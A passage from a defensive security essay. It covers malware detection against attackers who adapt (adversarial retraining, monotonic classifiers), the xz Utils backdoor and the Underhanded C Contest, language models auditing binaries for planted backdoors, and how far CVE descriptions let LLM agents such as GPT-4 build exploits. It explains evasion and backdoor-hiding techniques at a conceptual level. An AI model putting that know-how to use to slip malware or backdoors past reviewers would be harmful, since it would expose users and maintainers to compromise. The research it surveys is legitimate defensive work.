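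Three other teams relied mainly on matching each alert to a crash they had already produced. One gave a single verdict and another gave seven, all correct. The third gave eight, and two were wrong because it had matched crashes to invalid alerts. None could show that an alert was invalid, since failing to trigger a flaw doesn't prove that it is absent. A reviewer, human or model, can explain why an alert is mistaken, for example because another component already makes the check. But a model that reviews the work of a similar model may miss the same things.

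Finally, whoever finds a flaw can leave the proof to a separate tool or person. A fuzzer feeds huge numbers of altered inputs to a program until something breaks, without any knowledge of attacks. An ordinary fuzzer with sanitizers found 34 of the competition's 63 flaws by itself, including 30 of the 40 in C and 4 of the 23 in Java. The teams' systems triggered 22 flaws that it couldn't, mostly because language models worked out what the inputs had to look like. This required knowledge of file formats, text patterns and compression, which a model could learn from ordinary programming material. A model trained without exploit code might therefore still be able to prove many memory errors, and could leave some of the others to a fuzzer.

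People can also do the proving, but there are too few of them. Stenberg points out that a report without a reproducer moves the work to the maintainers, who still need one to understand the flaw and test the repair. Anthropic pays six firms to do this work and calls human review the step that limits its programme. By November the firms had reviewed about 17% of the models' candidate findings.

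## Detection when the attacker adapts

So far, the detectors have been tested mostly on files and logs from attackers who weren't reacting to them, but real attackers often do react. If an antivirus product blocks the fake Planner import tool, the tool's author can keep changing it until it gets through. Researchers call this evasion, which means changing an attack so that it still works but a detector no longer flags it. Ledin's best argument for teaching students to write viruses was about evasion. He thought people who had built malware would know which of its features an attacker can change.

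Evasion can be simple. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, recall that more than twenty years ago Lowd and Meek got spam past filters by adding words common in legitimate email. Attackers can disguise malware in a similar way. Suppose a detector gives a program 3 points for reading the browser's password store and 2 points for lacking a trusted company's digital signature. It subtracts a point for each ordinary feature, such as a help page or a settings menu, and flags any program with 4 points or more. The import tool scores 5. Adding two help pages lowers its score to 3, so it gets through, though it still steals Ana's passwords.

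### The worst case

A defender who expects evasion should choose the detector that does best after attackers have changed their files, which may not be the one that does best on the files she has. The standard formulation is:

choose θ to minimize: average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in A(x) of loss(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here x is a file, y is its true label, and θ stands for the settings of the detector f, such as the points above. The loss is high when the detector is wrong. A(x) is the set of all versions of x that an attacker could make without breaking what it does, and the maximum is the loss on the version the detector handles worst. For a harmless file, A(x) normally contains only the file itself, because its author isn't trying to disguise it.

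The defender uses knowledge of attacks to choose the set A(x). If the set is too small, the detector will look safe because nobody has tested it against the changes attackers make. If the set is too large, training will prepare the detector for files that could never exist, which usually causes more false alarms. According to *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), earlier researchers who retrained malware classifiers on simulated evasions saw false alarms rise drastically. The paper's method kept them low by allowing only small changes, measured in a way that suits the structure of PDF files.

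For the defender's safety, though, a set that is too large is better than one that is too small. If the defender's set B(x) contains every change in A(x), the set of changes the attacker can actually make to x, then the worst loss over B(x) is at least as high as the worst loss over A(x). A detector that withstands every change in B(x) therefore also withstands every change in A(x). The defender doesn't have to predict which change an attacker will make, as long as her set includes it.

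Researchers who study attacks on image recognition often allow a small change to every feature. *Adversarial Robustness with Nonuniform Perturbations* argues that this doesn't produce realistic examples of malware, whose features depend on one another. It uses patterns in ordinary data, such as which features occur together, to decide which changes to allow, and reports better results against realistic attacks. This requires no knowledge of attackers, but the data can't show whether an attacker could separate two features that usually occur together.

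### Changing numbers and changing programs

A classifier receives only a file's feature values, so researchers often simulate evasion by changing those values directly. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains why a real attacker can't do this. There is usually no way to turn a list of feature values back into a program, and some lists don't correspond to any working program. The attacker has to change the program itself, using changes available to him. The new version must still do its harm, look plausible to a person inspecting it, and survive automatic clean-up, such as the removal of unused code. Changes also have side effects. Adding one function may require adding others it depends on, and these may make the program look more suspicious.

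Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attacker can evade a classifier with a real program only if some permitted change to the feature values would also evade it. Such a change may exist even when no real program could produce it. Tests on feature values can therefore exaggerate the danger, but they can understate it only if the researchers permit too few changes.

An experiment in the same paper suggests that classifiers are vulnerable despite the obstacles real attackers face. The researchers automated the evasion of an Android malware classifier, assuming the attacker knew everything about it. Except for apps on which their software failed, they produced an evasive version of every malicious app the classifier had caught, taking under two minutes on average.

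Attackers also evaded a hardened classifier, whose designers had spread its weight over more features so that an attacker would have to change more of them. The attackers did have to change more features, but one addition to a program can change many at once, so the finished apps looked little different from those that evaded the ordinary classifier. The designers had measured an attacker's effort by the number of changed features, which made their classifier seem much safer than it was.

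### Retraining on evasions

The most direct defence is to produce evasions, add them to the training data with the correct label, retrain, and repeat until no new evasions appear. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tested this on classifiers that detect malicious PDF files. They generated evasions with EvadeML, a program by other researchers that alters a malicious PDF and uses a sandbox to check that it is still malicious. They also tried changing only the feature values, with a penalty for large changes, which takes less computation.

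In a third version, the simulated attacker could change any feature value except those of a few features that Tong and colleagues call conserved, which an attack needs in order to work. To find them, the researchers deleted one part of a malicious file at a time and ran the rest in a sandbox. If the malicious behaviour stopped, they put a harmless substitute in the part's place and ran the file again. A part counted as conserved if the attack failed both times. They then combined the results from many files. For SL2013, a classifier that uses 6,087 yes-or-no features of a PDF's structure, they found eight conserved features, four of which involve embedded scripts.

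The table shows the share of 100 malicious test files that EvadeML failed to disguise. Hidost is a later version of SL2013.

| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 16% | 2% |
| Retrained on changed feature values | 62% | 70% |
| The same, with conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |
| The same, with only script-related features fixed | 100% | 53% |
| Retrained on EvadeML's own evasions | 96% | 98% |

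Retraining on EvadeML's evasions worked well against EvadeML and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary files. But against MalGAN, a different attack that only adds content, most of the classifiers that had withstood EvadeML caught none of the disguised files. The classifiers retrained with conserved features caught all of them. One would expect the failures against MalGAN when A(x) is too small. EvadeML is a strong attack because it can add, delete and swap parts of a file, but it still produces only some of the files that an attacker could.

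Conserved features come close to what Ledin wanted, a list of the signs that an attacker can't change. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to choose the eight most useful features for SL2013, only three were conserved. Many features that separate malicious files from harmless ones are there only because attackers didn't bother to change them. Fixing only the script-related features, which Tong and colleagues thought an expert would choose, gave the best results for SL2013 but much worse ones for Hidost. Experiments on existing malware produced a better list for Hidost, and they don't require anyone to write malware or even fully understand how each file works.

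Conserved features aren't enough by themselves. A classifier that used only the eight conserved features withstood EvadeML completely, but it missed 11% of malicious files when set to flag 4% of harmless ones. Harmless PDFs can contain scripts too. Retraining let the original classifier keep its other features while relying less on those attackers can change. On ordinary files, the retrained classifier did nearly as well as the original, though slightly worse when the defender could tolerate very few false alarms.

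### Scores that can only rise

MalGAN only adds content, and so did the attacker who gave the import tool two help pages. A detector can rule out such attacks entirely if added content never lowers a file's score. Researchers call such a detector monotonic. If S is the set of a file's features and o is any set of additions, then:

score(S ∪ o) ≥ score(S)

The defender can check this from how the detector combines the features, without simulating any attack. In the example, she can stop subtracting points for ordinary features. The import tool will then score 5 however many help pages it has.

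But the monotonic detector can also flag harmless programs. Suppose a hobbyist publishes a password manager without a trusted signature, and it reads the browser's password store so that users can move their passwords. The monotonic detector gives it a score of 5 and flags it, whereas the old detector would have counted its ten ordinary features and let it through with a score of −5. A signed password manager scores only 3, because the monotonic detector still counts evidence of harmlessness that attackers can't easily fake.

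*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) describes such a classifier, built from boosted decision trees and tested on Windows programs from 2011 to 2014. It relies on the general assumption that attackers can easily add things to malware but can't easily remove what the malware needs. Incer and colleagues still had to judge how this assumption applied to each kind of feature. They kept imported functions and file operations, for example, because malware typically needs them, and dropped network addresses, which attackers can easily change. They kept 8 of 13 categories, one of them only in part.

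At about 1% false alarms, the monotonic classifier caught 61.9% of malware and an ordinary one caught 74.6%. Incer and colleagues call this gap of about 13 percentage points the cost of security, though some of it probably comes from the dropped features rather than the monotonic rule. They narrowed the gap by combining a monotonic and an ordinary classifier and flagging any file that either one flagged. The combination caught 73% of malware, again with about 1% false alarms, and the monotonic part alone caught 56%. An attacker limited to the changes the researchers considered easy could therefore not disguise that 56%, but might disguise the other 17%.

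Pierazzi and colleagues thought monotonic classifiers were promising but objected to their false alarms and manually chosen features. They also asked whether an attacker could instead add a small piece of malware to a harmless app. The formula partly addresses this, because the combined app must score at least as high as the added piece would by itself. But a small piece may have too few suspicious features to be flagged.

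*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes two ways to make a detector robust. A defender can use any classifier with only features that are hard for attackers to change, or a monotonic classifier with only features that attackers can increase but not decrease. The paper proves that every robust classifier is equivalent to a monotonic one after suitable processing of its features. It also notes that attackers can decrease many common features, such as histograms. For example, they can lower the share of a file's bytes that are zero by adding other bytes.

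*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same idea to behaviour. Its models read a log of what a program does, and each new line can make the program look more malicious but never less. Such a model can raise an alarm while the program is still running, because nothing the program does later can reverse the verdict.

The database query that lists every deletion across firms on Planner is a simple monotonic detector. Ben can add a thousand ordinary deletions of his own projects, and the query will still list his deletion of Ana's project. But the query works only if people use their own accounts. If Ben logs in with Ana's stolen password and deletes her project, the database records a deletion within one firm, and the query won't list it.

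### Android apps that adapt every month

Herzog and colleagues ran the most recent of these tests, on Android apps from Google Play. They trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month, and measured their performance from July 2022 to December 2024. To simulate an analyst's review, they gave the detectors correct labels for 400 apps each month, usually the ones the detectors were least certain about.

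The simulated attackers could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to each malicious app but couldn't remove anything. The researchers calculated how these additions would change the app's features instead of building every modified app. When the modified apps never entered the training data, the strongest attacker evaded nearly all the ordinary detectors at least 95% of the time. Even an attacker who knew nothing about the detector and added code at random succeeded 62% of the time on average. None of the five attackers ever evaded a monotonic detector, as is mathematically guaranteed.

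In a more realistic test, attackers modified every malicious app, and the 400 apps that the analyst labelled could include modified ones. In a harder version, the attackers kept modifying each app until the detector was so confident it was harmless that the analyst was unlikely to check it. The table gives F1 scores.

| Detector | Monotonic | No evasion | Evasion, with monthly retraining | Evasion that also avoids the analyst |
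|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (a simple linear classifier) | No | 0.305 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 0.381 | 0.091 | 0.054 |
| DRMD (neural network) | No | 0.436 | 0.323 | 0.341 |
| Unrestricted version of MalSets | No | 0.481 | 0.367 | 0.303 |
| Monotonic boosted trees, as in Incer and colleagues | Yes | 0.239 | 0.239 | 0.239 |
| MalSets, the researchers' own detector | Yes | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.384 |

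On the separate-skills view, fresh examples should be enough to restore a detector. They greatly helped DRMD and the unrestricted version of MalSets but hardly helped the other detectors. Attackers still disguised about a quarter of the malware that those first two detectors would otherwise have caught. Defenders didn't have to attack anything to get these examples, since the attackers supplied them and an analyst labelled them.

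In the fourth column, MalSets beats its unrestricted version by a small margin, within the variation between training runs, and it does much worse when nobody evades. Herzog and colleagues assumed that every malware author adapts. If a company's attackers rarely try to evade detection, it would probably be better off with the unrestricted detector, or with a combination like the one Incer and colleagues built. Companies that expect determined attackers have more reason to accept MalSets's weaker performance without evasion in exchange for its guarantee.

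MalSets rates each feature separately on 200 learned scales and keeps only the highest rating on each scale. It adds these ratings up with weights that can't be negative, so an extra feature can raise the total but never lower it. MalSets loses less accuracy than older monotonic detectors, partly because it uses every feature of an app. A monotonic detector can't flag a malicious app without also flagging any harmless app that has all the same features and more. The researchers found that this problem affected 32% of malware when detectors used a fixed list of 10,000 features, and 3% when they used every feature.

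MalSets can read every feature because it uses a text encoder from OpenAI, which turns any text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. This matters on Android, where 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never appeared in the training year. Reading them all raised the unrestricted detector's F1 score from 0.429 to 0.481 when no attacker tried to evade it. But when the detector wasn't retrained on modified apps, the strongest attacker still evaded it 96.5% of the time. Three other encoders did no better. Using the meaning of the features made the detector more accurate on ordinary malware but gave little protection against an attacker who knew how it worked.

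This result doesn't show how well a language model would do at reading and reasoning about a program's code. Such a model might correctly treat help pages as irrelevant to stealing passwords. But it would lack a guarantee like that of MalSets, which depends on rating each feature separately. When a language model reads a whole file at once, added text can change how it interprets everything else. A developer could avoid this problem by having the model answer a fixed question about each part of the file separately, such as whether that part reads saved passwords, and combining the answers with a monotonic rule.

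### Who has to understand the attacker

A monotonic detector needs no model of the attacker beyond the rule that added content can't lower a score. But people have to decide which features are safe to use, and they can be wrong. Incer and colleagues assumed that attackers who pack their malware have a good reason to and won't stop. Herzog and colleagues didn't test attackers who remove or disguise malicious features. They acknowledge that this is feasible, but describe removing such features without breaking the malware as an open problem. Microsoft also says that an attacker has to remove malicious features to evade a monotonic model.

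Tong and colleagues tested their own assumptions by designing an attack against them. The attack exploited a fault in the program that extracts features from PDF files, so the conserved features were still in the file but never reached the classifier. A classifier that relied only on conserved features then caught none of the malicious files. Knowing how malicious PDFs work would not have revealed this weakness, because it was in the defenders' own software. Finding it required examining the detector as an attacker would, which is good evidence that defenders benefit from having someone who thinks about how to defeat their tools. However, the version retrained with conserved features still caught 98% of the files, although its training had not included this attack.

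Testing a detector in this way takes less skill than writing a new attack. EvadeML and the Android tool of Pierazzi and colleagues modify existing malware, so they don't have to find a vulnerability or write an exploit. They need a supply of working malicious files and a way to check that a changed file still works. The detector itself does not need the skill used to test it. Zhuo and colleagues proposed keeping attacking agents in an isolated laboratory and releasing only defensive ones. Malware researchers already do something similar when they release a retrained classifier without the tool that generated the evasions.

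A language model trained without exploit code could therefore probably work as part of a robust detector. It might be less useful for deciding which features malware can't do without, particularly if its developer had also removed descriptions of malware from the training data. Defenders would need other people or tools to identify those features, and would have to repeat the work whenever attackers found an easy way to make a change the defenders had thought too difficult.

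## Finding malicious code that was written to look innocent

Evasion usually means getting malware past a detection program. An attacker who contributes to someone else's software also has to get past people, who may read the changes before accepting them, so the attacker needs malicious code that looks like ordinary work.

The easiest way to disguise malicious code is to make it look like an honest mistake. Suppose the programmer who wrote Planner's deletion function left out the ownership check on purpose, so that a friend could delete a competitor's projects. The function now contains a backdoor, a deliberate way of giving someone hidden access, but it looks just as it would if the omission were accidental. A reviewer can't tell from the code what the programmer intended, but she can still report the flaw, and the repair is the same either way. Intent matters when she has to decide whether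 to trust the programmer's other work.

### The xz Utils backdoor

For years Lasse Collin was the main developer of the xz Utils compression tool. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses public emails and code changes to reconstruct how he lost control of it. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small improvements, which still look harmless. The following spring, two people started complaining that Collin was too slow and pressed him to hand the project to someone else. Collin answered that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". The complainers were probably fakes, since their email addresses seem to appear nowhere else on the internet. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a release for the first time.

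Jia Tan carried out the attack in two parts in February 2024. The first was hidden code, added to some compressed test files. A compression tool needs test files, including damaged ones, and the project's notes had long explained that people had made many of them by hand. Nobody expected to be able to read them. The second part was an altered build script that extracted the hidden code and inserted it into the finished program. According to Tukaani (2024), the project's website, this script was only in the packages that people download and never in the repository, the public record of the source code. Release packages often contain build files that the repository lacks, so an extra one wasn't suspicious by itself.

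On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins indirectly loads xz's library. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on those systems without logging in. It had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux when Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, exposed it on March 29.

### What Freund noticed and what he worked out

Freund first noticed the xz backdoor because a login program was using too much processor time, not because his logins took half a second too long, as the story is often told. He explains in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024) that he was measuring a small change in PostgreSQL's speed and needed an otherwise idle machine, but the login program kept using the processor. It was reacting to strangers' login attempts, which failed immediately and should have used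 almost no processor time. He measured the login delay later, and Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports login times of about 0.3 seconds without the backdoor and 0.8 seconds with it. The delay gave him a quick way to tell whether the backdoor was active, since the backdoor shut down under some debugging tools and sometimes vanished when he rebuilt the library.

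Most of what he needed to know had nothing to do with attacks:

| What Freund found | What he had to know |
|---|---|
| The login program was using the processor on an idle machine | What an idle machine normally does |
| His profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, could not name the functions responsible | That the names should have appeared |
| The build replaced one file with a different and much larger version | That compilers normally produce the same output from the same source |
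| The release package contained something that the repository didn't | How open-source projects publish releases |
| The hidden code ran before the login program had checked who was connecting | That an attacker could use this to get in |

Only the last row concerns attackers, and it requires an understanding of logins, not practice at breaking into them. Freund wrote that he was not "a security researcher, nor a reverse engineer". When he published his warning, he had not yet worked out what the hidden code checked before letting someone in. Another engineer, Florian Weimer, had been the first to isolate that code. Thomas Roccia, a Microsoft security researcher who appeared on the podcast with Freund, thought most malware researchers wouldn't have worked out what was happening. Although he was being polite to a fellow guest, he may well be right, because following the symptoms took broad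 experience of how Linux systems fit together.

Other people had seen a symptom without finding the backdoor. On March 4, developers at Red Hat began getting error reports about the backdoor's entry point from Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory mistakes. Four days later, Jia Tan published a fake fix, then quietly replaced the hidden code with a version that avoided the errors. Freund had also seen a similar error. In a comment under *A backdoor in xz* (2024), he says he remembered it only after the processor use had made him suspicious, and that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences".

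The anomaly was also partly the attacker's mistake. Freund noticed the slowdown from the backdoor's setup, not anyone using it, and a more efficient backdoor might have gone unnoticed. One success is therefore weak evidence of how often this method works. Nobody knows how many backdoors have never slowed anything down, although Freund notes that people have caught a few other attempts at an earlier stage.

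### A contest in writing innocent-looking code

Scott Craver, who teaches information security at Binghamton University, has run the Underhanded C Contest since 2005. Contestants write a short, readable C program that secretly misbehaves. The Underhanded C Contest (2015) used a problem from nuclear disarmament. Two countries want to check that each is destroying real warheads without revealing how the warheads work, so a computer compares each warhead's radiation with a reference measurement and reports only whether they match. Contestants had to write the comparison so that the host country could sometimes pass off a fake warhead as real, while ordinary mismatches still failed.

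Entries scored higher if they were shorter and more readable, and if their faults could pass for honest errors once found. Contestants explained their tricks in a separate file so that the judges could first read the code without help.

*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports more than 40 entries, about a third of which relied on calculations with undefined results, such as zero divided by zero. In C, any ordinary comparison with such a result counts as false, so if a program treats "not below the threshold" as a match, an undefined result will match. Craver thought reviewers would often catch this, because a division without a check for zero makes C programmers nervous. They learn this from their own bugs, so they don't need experience of attacks.

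Linus Åkesson's winning entry contained no line that looked wrong. Two of its files used the same name for different kinds of number, so one file stored each measurement in eight bytes and the other read it as two numbers of four bytes each. The comparison therefore ignored half of the measurements and compressed the rest, which made a little plutonium look much like a lot. A country could leave a small amount of real material in a fake warhead and make up the missing radiation with something else that showed up in the ignored half of the measurements.

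Åkesson (2016), in *Faking Fissile Material*, published the 66 lines and invited readers to spot the flaw and "(less likely) figure out how it can be exploited". Åkesson, who designed the trick, therefore expected spotting the flaw to be easier than working out how to exploit it. A reviewer who noticed that the two files disagreed could report it without thinking about warheads. But she would have to compare definitions across files, which few people do when the code in front of them looks normal.

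The contest can't show how well forewarned reviewers do, because Craver didn't report how many tricks the judges found before reading the explanations. A class exercise run by Dan Wallach came closer to testing this. Teams of students first hid changes in voting software, then played regulators who had to approve another team's code. They found the changes often but not always. Since every team had just practised hiding changes, the exercise can't show whether that practice helped, which Ledin's side would need to know.

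These reviewers also had a large advantage over anyone who read xz's changes, because they knew there was something to find. Readers of Financial Cryptography (2013) had the same advantage when it passed on a challenge to find a bug that David Wagner and Ka-Ping Yee had deliberately put into voting software for a study. In real projects nearly every change is honest, and a reviewer who examined each one as suspiciously as a contest entry would have little time for other work. Edmundson and colleagues found that, without such a warning, reviewers miss many flaws even when nobody is hiding them.

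### Models looking for planted backdoors

Language models can scrutinize code for longer than people can, and several have now been given a test like Wallach's. For BinaryAudit, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, put backdoors into open-source network programs, including a web server and a program that assigns network addresses. They then compiled the programs, which removes most of the names and structure that make source code readable. An AI agent received the compiled program and free analysis tools, and usually had to locate the function containing the backdoor. The researchers say a skilled analyst could have spotted these backdoors relatively easily.

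In February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. The models falsely reported a backdoor or some other problem 28% of the time when given clean programs.

One of Opus 4.6's failures resembles the Valgrind episode. The researchers had made the address program run any command it found in a certain kind of network message. Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran commands, but decided, without checking where the commands came from, that this was probably how the program normally ran scripts. Following data through a program is an ordinary programming skill, so knowing more about attacks would have helped mainly by making the model less willing to accept the innocent explanation. Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake, describing in detail how an attacker could run commands through a setting that the program reads only as a number.

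The later results in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* cover 26 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors but flagged 17% of clean programs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, found 46% and flagged no clean programs.

Suppose a company checks 10,000 programs, 10 of which contain a backdoor. At Gemini's rates, it would get about 5 real alarms and 1,700 false ones. GPT-5.2-Codex looks far better, but the benchmark is too small to show how much better. According to Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.5*, GPT-5.2-Codex's score is based on 99 runs, and only some of them used clean programs. Even if all 99 had, a model that flags 3% of clean programs on average would have a 5% chance of flagging none, and at that rate the company would still get about 300 false alarms. Grabowski and colleagues want a false alarm rate below 0.001%. Showing that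 a model had reached it would take about 300,000 runs on clean programs without a false alarm.

These scores are another reason to think that a model that is better at producing attacks is not always better at recognizing them. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 exploited more than three times as many flaws as Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. In BinaryAudit, GPT-5.4 found 2% of the backdoors at its ordinary setting and 18% at its highest, while the other two found 49%. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and refusals or a lack of persistence may explain some of GPT-5.4's low score. But this order would be surprising if skill at building exploits were what made a model good at finding backdoors. All of these models are several months old, and newer ones probably find more.

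### Malicious packages

Programmers get much of their code from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Almost anyone can upload a package, and other people's computers install it automatically. The security company Sonatype had counted 704,102 malicious packages by 2024, according to *MalGuard* (2025). Attackers also take over packages that people already trust. In September 2025, attackers put code for stealing cryptocurrency into 18 npm packages that together had over two billion downloads a week, according to *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026).

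Few attackers spend two years preparing one package, so much of this malware should be easier to recognize than the xz backdoor. The difficulty is the number of harmless packages. A detector described in *One Detector Fits All* (2025) checked 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days, or about 2,500 a day. With a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless packages, it found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised 2 false alarms:

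precision = 2.48 / (2.48 + 2) ≈ 55%

More than half of the alarms were real, which meets Axelsson's standard for alarms that people will trust. The standard was easier to meet because at least one in every 1,000 packages is malicious, a much higher base rate than in his example. Nobody inspected all the other packages by hand, so we don't know how many malicious ones the detector missed.

The researchers also ran the detector for a large software company that used only 1,596 packages in the same number of days. With so few packages, they could set a much looser threshold, meant to flag 10% of harmless packages, and still raise only 1.24 false alarms a day. A single company can therefore tolerate a higher false-positive rate than the people who run PyPI.

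Earlier tools may have done much worse. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) cites a 2023 Dark Reading headline, "One-third of popular PyPI packages mistakenly flagged as malicious".

*MalTotal* (2026) uses a language model to judge what a package's code does. It sometimes flags harmless code that does risky things, and it misses attacks that work through long, indirect chains of steps. The xz backdoor used such a chain, with its parts spread over test files, a build script and another project's login program. Stricter instructions might catch more of these attacks, but with more false alarms.

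Simpler models can also classify packages, but *MalGuard* notes that they usually don't explain their classifications. Maintainers need a reason to delete somebody's package.

### What a reviewer needs to know

Knowing the tricks helps a reviewer decide where to look. Anyone who has read Craver's results will check whether an undefined number can reach a comparison, and anyone who knows the xz story will be wary of test files that nobody can read. According to the Underhanded C Contest's *FAQ*, part of the contest's purpose is to identify such tactics and find out what makes them possible. But Craver's readers can learn these tricks without inventing any. Knowing tricks also mainly helps reviewers find ones that people have already used, and before the xz backdoor was discovered, nobody seems to have been looking for one in the test files of a compression library.

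Comparing code with its stated purpose works even when the trick is new. In the first backdoored release of xz, no test used the new test files. A reviewer who asked what each file was for could have noticed this, though she would probably have assumed that somebody had forgotten to add the tests. Åkesson's function was supposed to compare whole measurements. A tester who altered the second half of one would have seen almost no change in the internal score, even without knowing why.

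Rebuilding software is more mechanical. If several people independently build the same source and get identical programs, nobody has slipped something into one person's build. Rebuilding xz from the release package would have reproduced the backdoor, because the package contained it. A build from the repository would have been clean, so comparing the two could have exposed the difference. Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository on the day Freund reported the problem privately. The comparison would have to account for the harmless extra files in release packages, or it would raise a false alarm at nearly every release. It also wouldn't catch Åkesson's flaw, which is in the source itself.

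Watching a program run requires the least knowledge of its code. But it reveals little if a backdoor waits for a secret signal or stops working when somebody examines it, and the xz backdoor did both.

All of these checks need patience more than skill at attacking, and each would have missed something. After the discovery, Collin went through the project's changes one at a time. Although he was an expert on the code and knew exactly whom to distrust, he didn't publish the first version of his notes until mid-April or the finished version until the end of May.

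A language model could do much of this checking faster, including the tedious work of comparing files with their purpose. But a developer who kept exploit code out of the training data by removing every document that contained it would also remove the best explanations of hidden code, which usually include the code. Freund attached the extracted parts of the backdoor to his public warning, and Craver printed long passages from the entries he discussed.

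## Whether an explanation is enough to rebuild the attack

Explanations of hidden code usually include the code, but people can explain most other attacks without showing any. A notice to Planner's customers might mention only that an update fixes a security problem, or it might name the faulty function and describe the request that exploits it. More detail helps both defenders and attackers, so a publisher would want to know how much a reader needs to rebuild the attack.

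### From an effect to an attack

Suppose that Planner makes thumbnails of the pictures its customers upload. Each picture file states how much data it contains, and the thumbnail function trusts this number, so a false one makes it read memory it shouldn't. Someone could describe this flaw at seven levels of detail:

| Level | For the thumbnail flaw | Who needs it for defence | What it spares an attacker |
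|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | An uploaded picture can crash the server | Someone noticing or reporting an intrusion | Wondering whether there is a flaw |
| Class of flaw | A missing length check | A reviewer deciding what to look for | Trying other kinds of flaw |
| Faulty component | The thumbnail function | The programmer who repairs it | Searching the program |
| Triggering condition | The stated length is larger than the real one | A reviewer judging the function, or anyone explaining the attack | Working out when the function fails |
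| Crashing input | A picture that causes the crash | Someone confirming the flaw or testing the repair | Building a file that gets as far as the faulty line |
| Working exploit | A picture that runs the attacker's code on a test copy | Sometimes, whoever rates the flaw's severity | Turning a crash into control |
| Reliable attack on a defended target | A picture that does this on Planner's real servers | People testing Planner's other defences | Nearly everything except choosing a victim |

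Most recognition requires no more detail than the triggering condition. To notice an intrusion, an analyst may need to know only its effect and some facts about her own network. Judging the thumbnail function, explaining an attack on it and writing a good filter for uploads all require knowing the triggering condition. A filter that rejects every picture with a false length will stop exploits that nobody has written yet, while one that looks for pieces of a known exploit may miss the next one.

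Classifying a file may not need any of these levels, because malware such as the fake import tool often exploits no flaw. But anyone who can program and is told that the tool reads the browser's saved passwords and sends them to a server could probably write something similar.

How far apart the levels are depends on the flaw. With Planner's missing ownership check, the triggering condition is practically the exploit, so a complete answer to Ana's questions contains the attack. An attacker who knows the triggering condition for the thumbnail flaw still has a lot of difficult work to do.

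The risk of publishing an explanation also depends on timing. Planner's owners run the main copy of Planner, so they can safely explain the missing check once they have added it. If the thumbnail function comes from a library that thousands of companies use, an explanation remains useful to attackers until all those companies have installed the fix.

### GPT-4 with and without the description

A CVE entry usually gives the faulty product and the flaw's effect, and often the type of flaw and the affected component. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested whether a language model could build an attack from a CVE entry. They collected 15 known flaws in open-source software, mostly websites and web tools, and recreated them in an isolated environment. Their agent was 91 lines of code that gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a web browser, a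 terminal and web search.

With the CVE description, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. Without the description, it exploited one flaw (7%). Nine other models that received the descriptions exploited none, as did two widely used vulnerability scanners. Fang and colleagues concluded that their agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

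Their results don't quite fit this explanation. Without the description, the agent still identified the correct flaw in 5 of the 15 cases, but it exploited only one of those five. It exploited 87% of the flaws described to it, so if finding the flaw had been the only obstacle, it should have exploited about four. It may have used up its budget while searching, or identified the flaws only vaguely. Either way, it recognized four flaws that it failed to exploit, which is more evidence that recognition doesn't require production.

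The description may also have helped the agent look up an exploit that someone else had written, since it could search the web. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. Most were only a few lines long, and the official US vulnerability database linked to them. Fang and colleagues chose mostly flaws published after GPT-4's training ended, which prevents the model from remembering an exploit but not from finding one online. They didn't release the agent's outputs, so outsiders can't check whether it found one.

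Rohlf gave GPT-4 the description of one of the flaws but no web access, and it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits included. One test proves little, but it shows how a short description can omit what an attacker needs. His criticism of the experiment is convincing. He also doubted that language models could exploit complex or novel flaws, which was reasonable in April 2024, but they now can.

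### From a short description to a crash

CyberGym avoids much of this problem because it runs every submission and is far larger than Fang and colleagues' set. It also gives agents different amounts of information about the same flaws. The description in the standard test has a median length of 24 words. It usually covers the type of flaw, its rough location and its cause, so it extends roughly to the triggering condition. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 with less information and with more:

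| What the agent received | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|
| Only the faulty code | 3.5% |
| The code and a description | 9.4% |
| Also a record of where the program was when it crashed | 13.1% |
| Also the repair and the repaired code | 17.1% |

Each addition helped, and the description nearly tripled the success rate. But even when given the repair, which shows exactly what was wrong, GPT-4.1 failed on five out of six flaws. In 2025, knowing a flaw's location and cause was usually not enough for this model to produce a crash, let alone an exploit.

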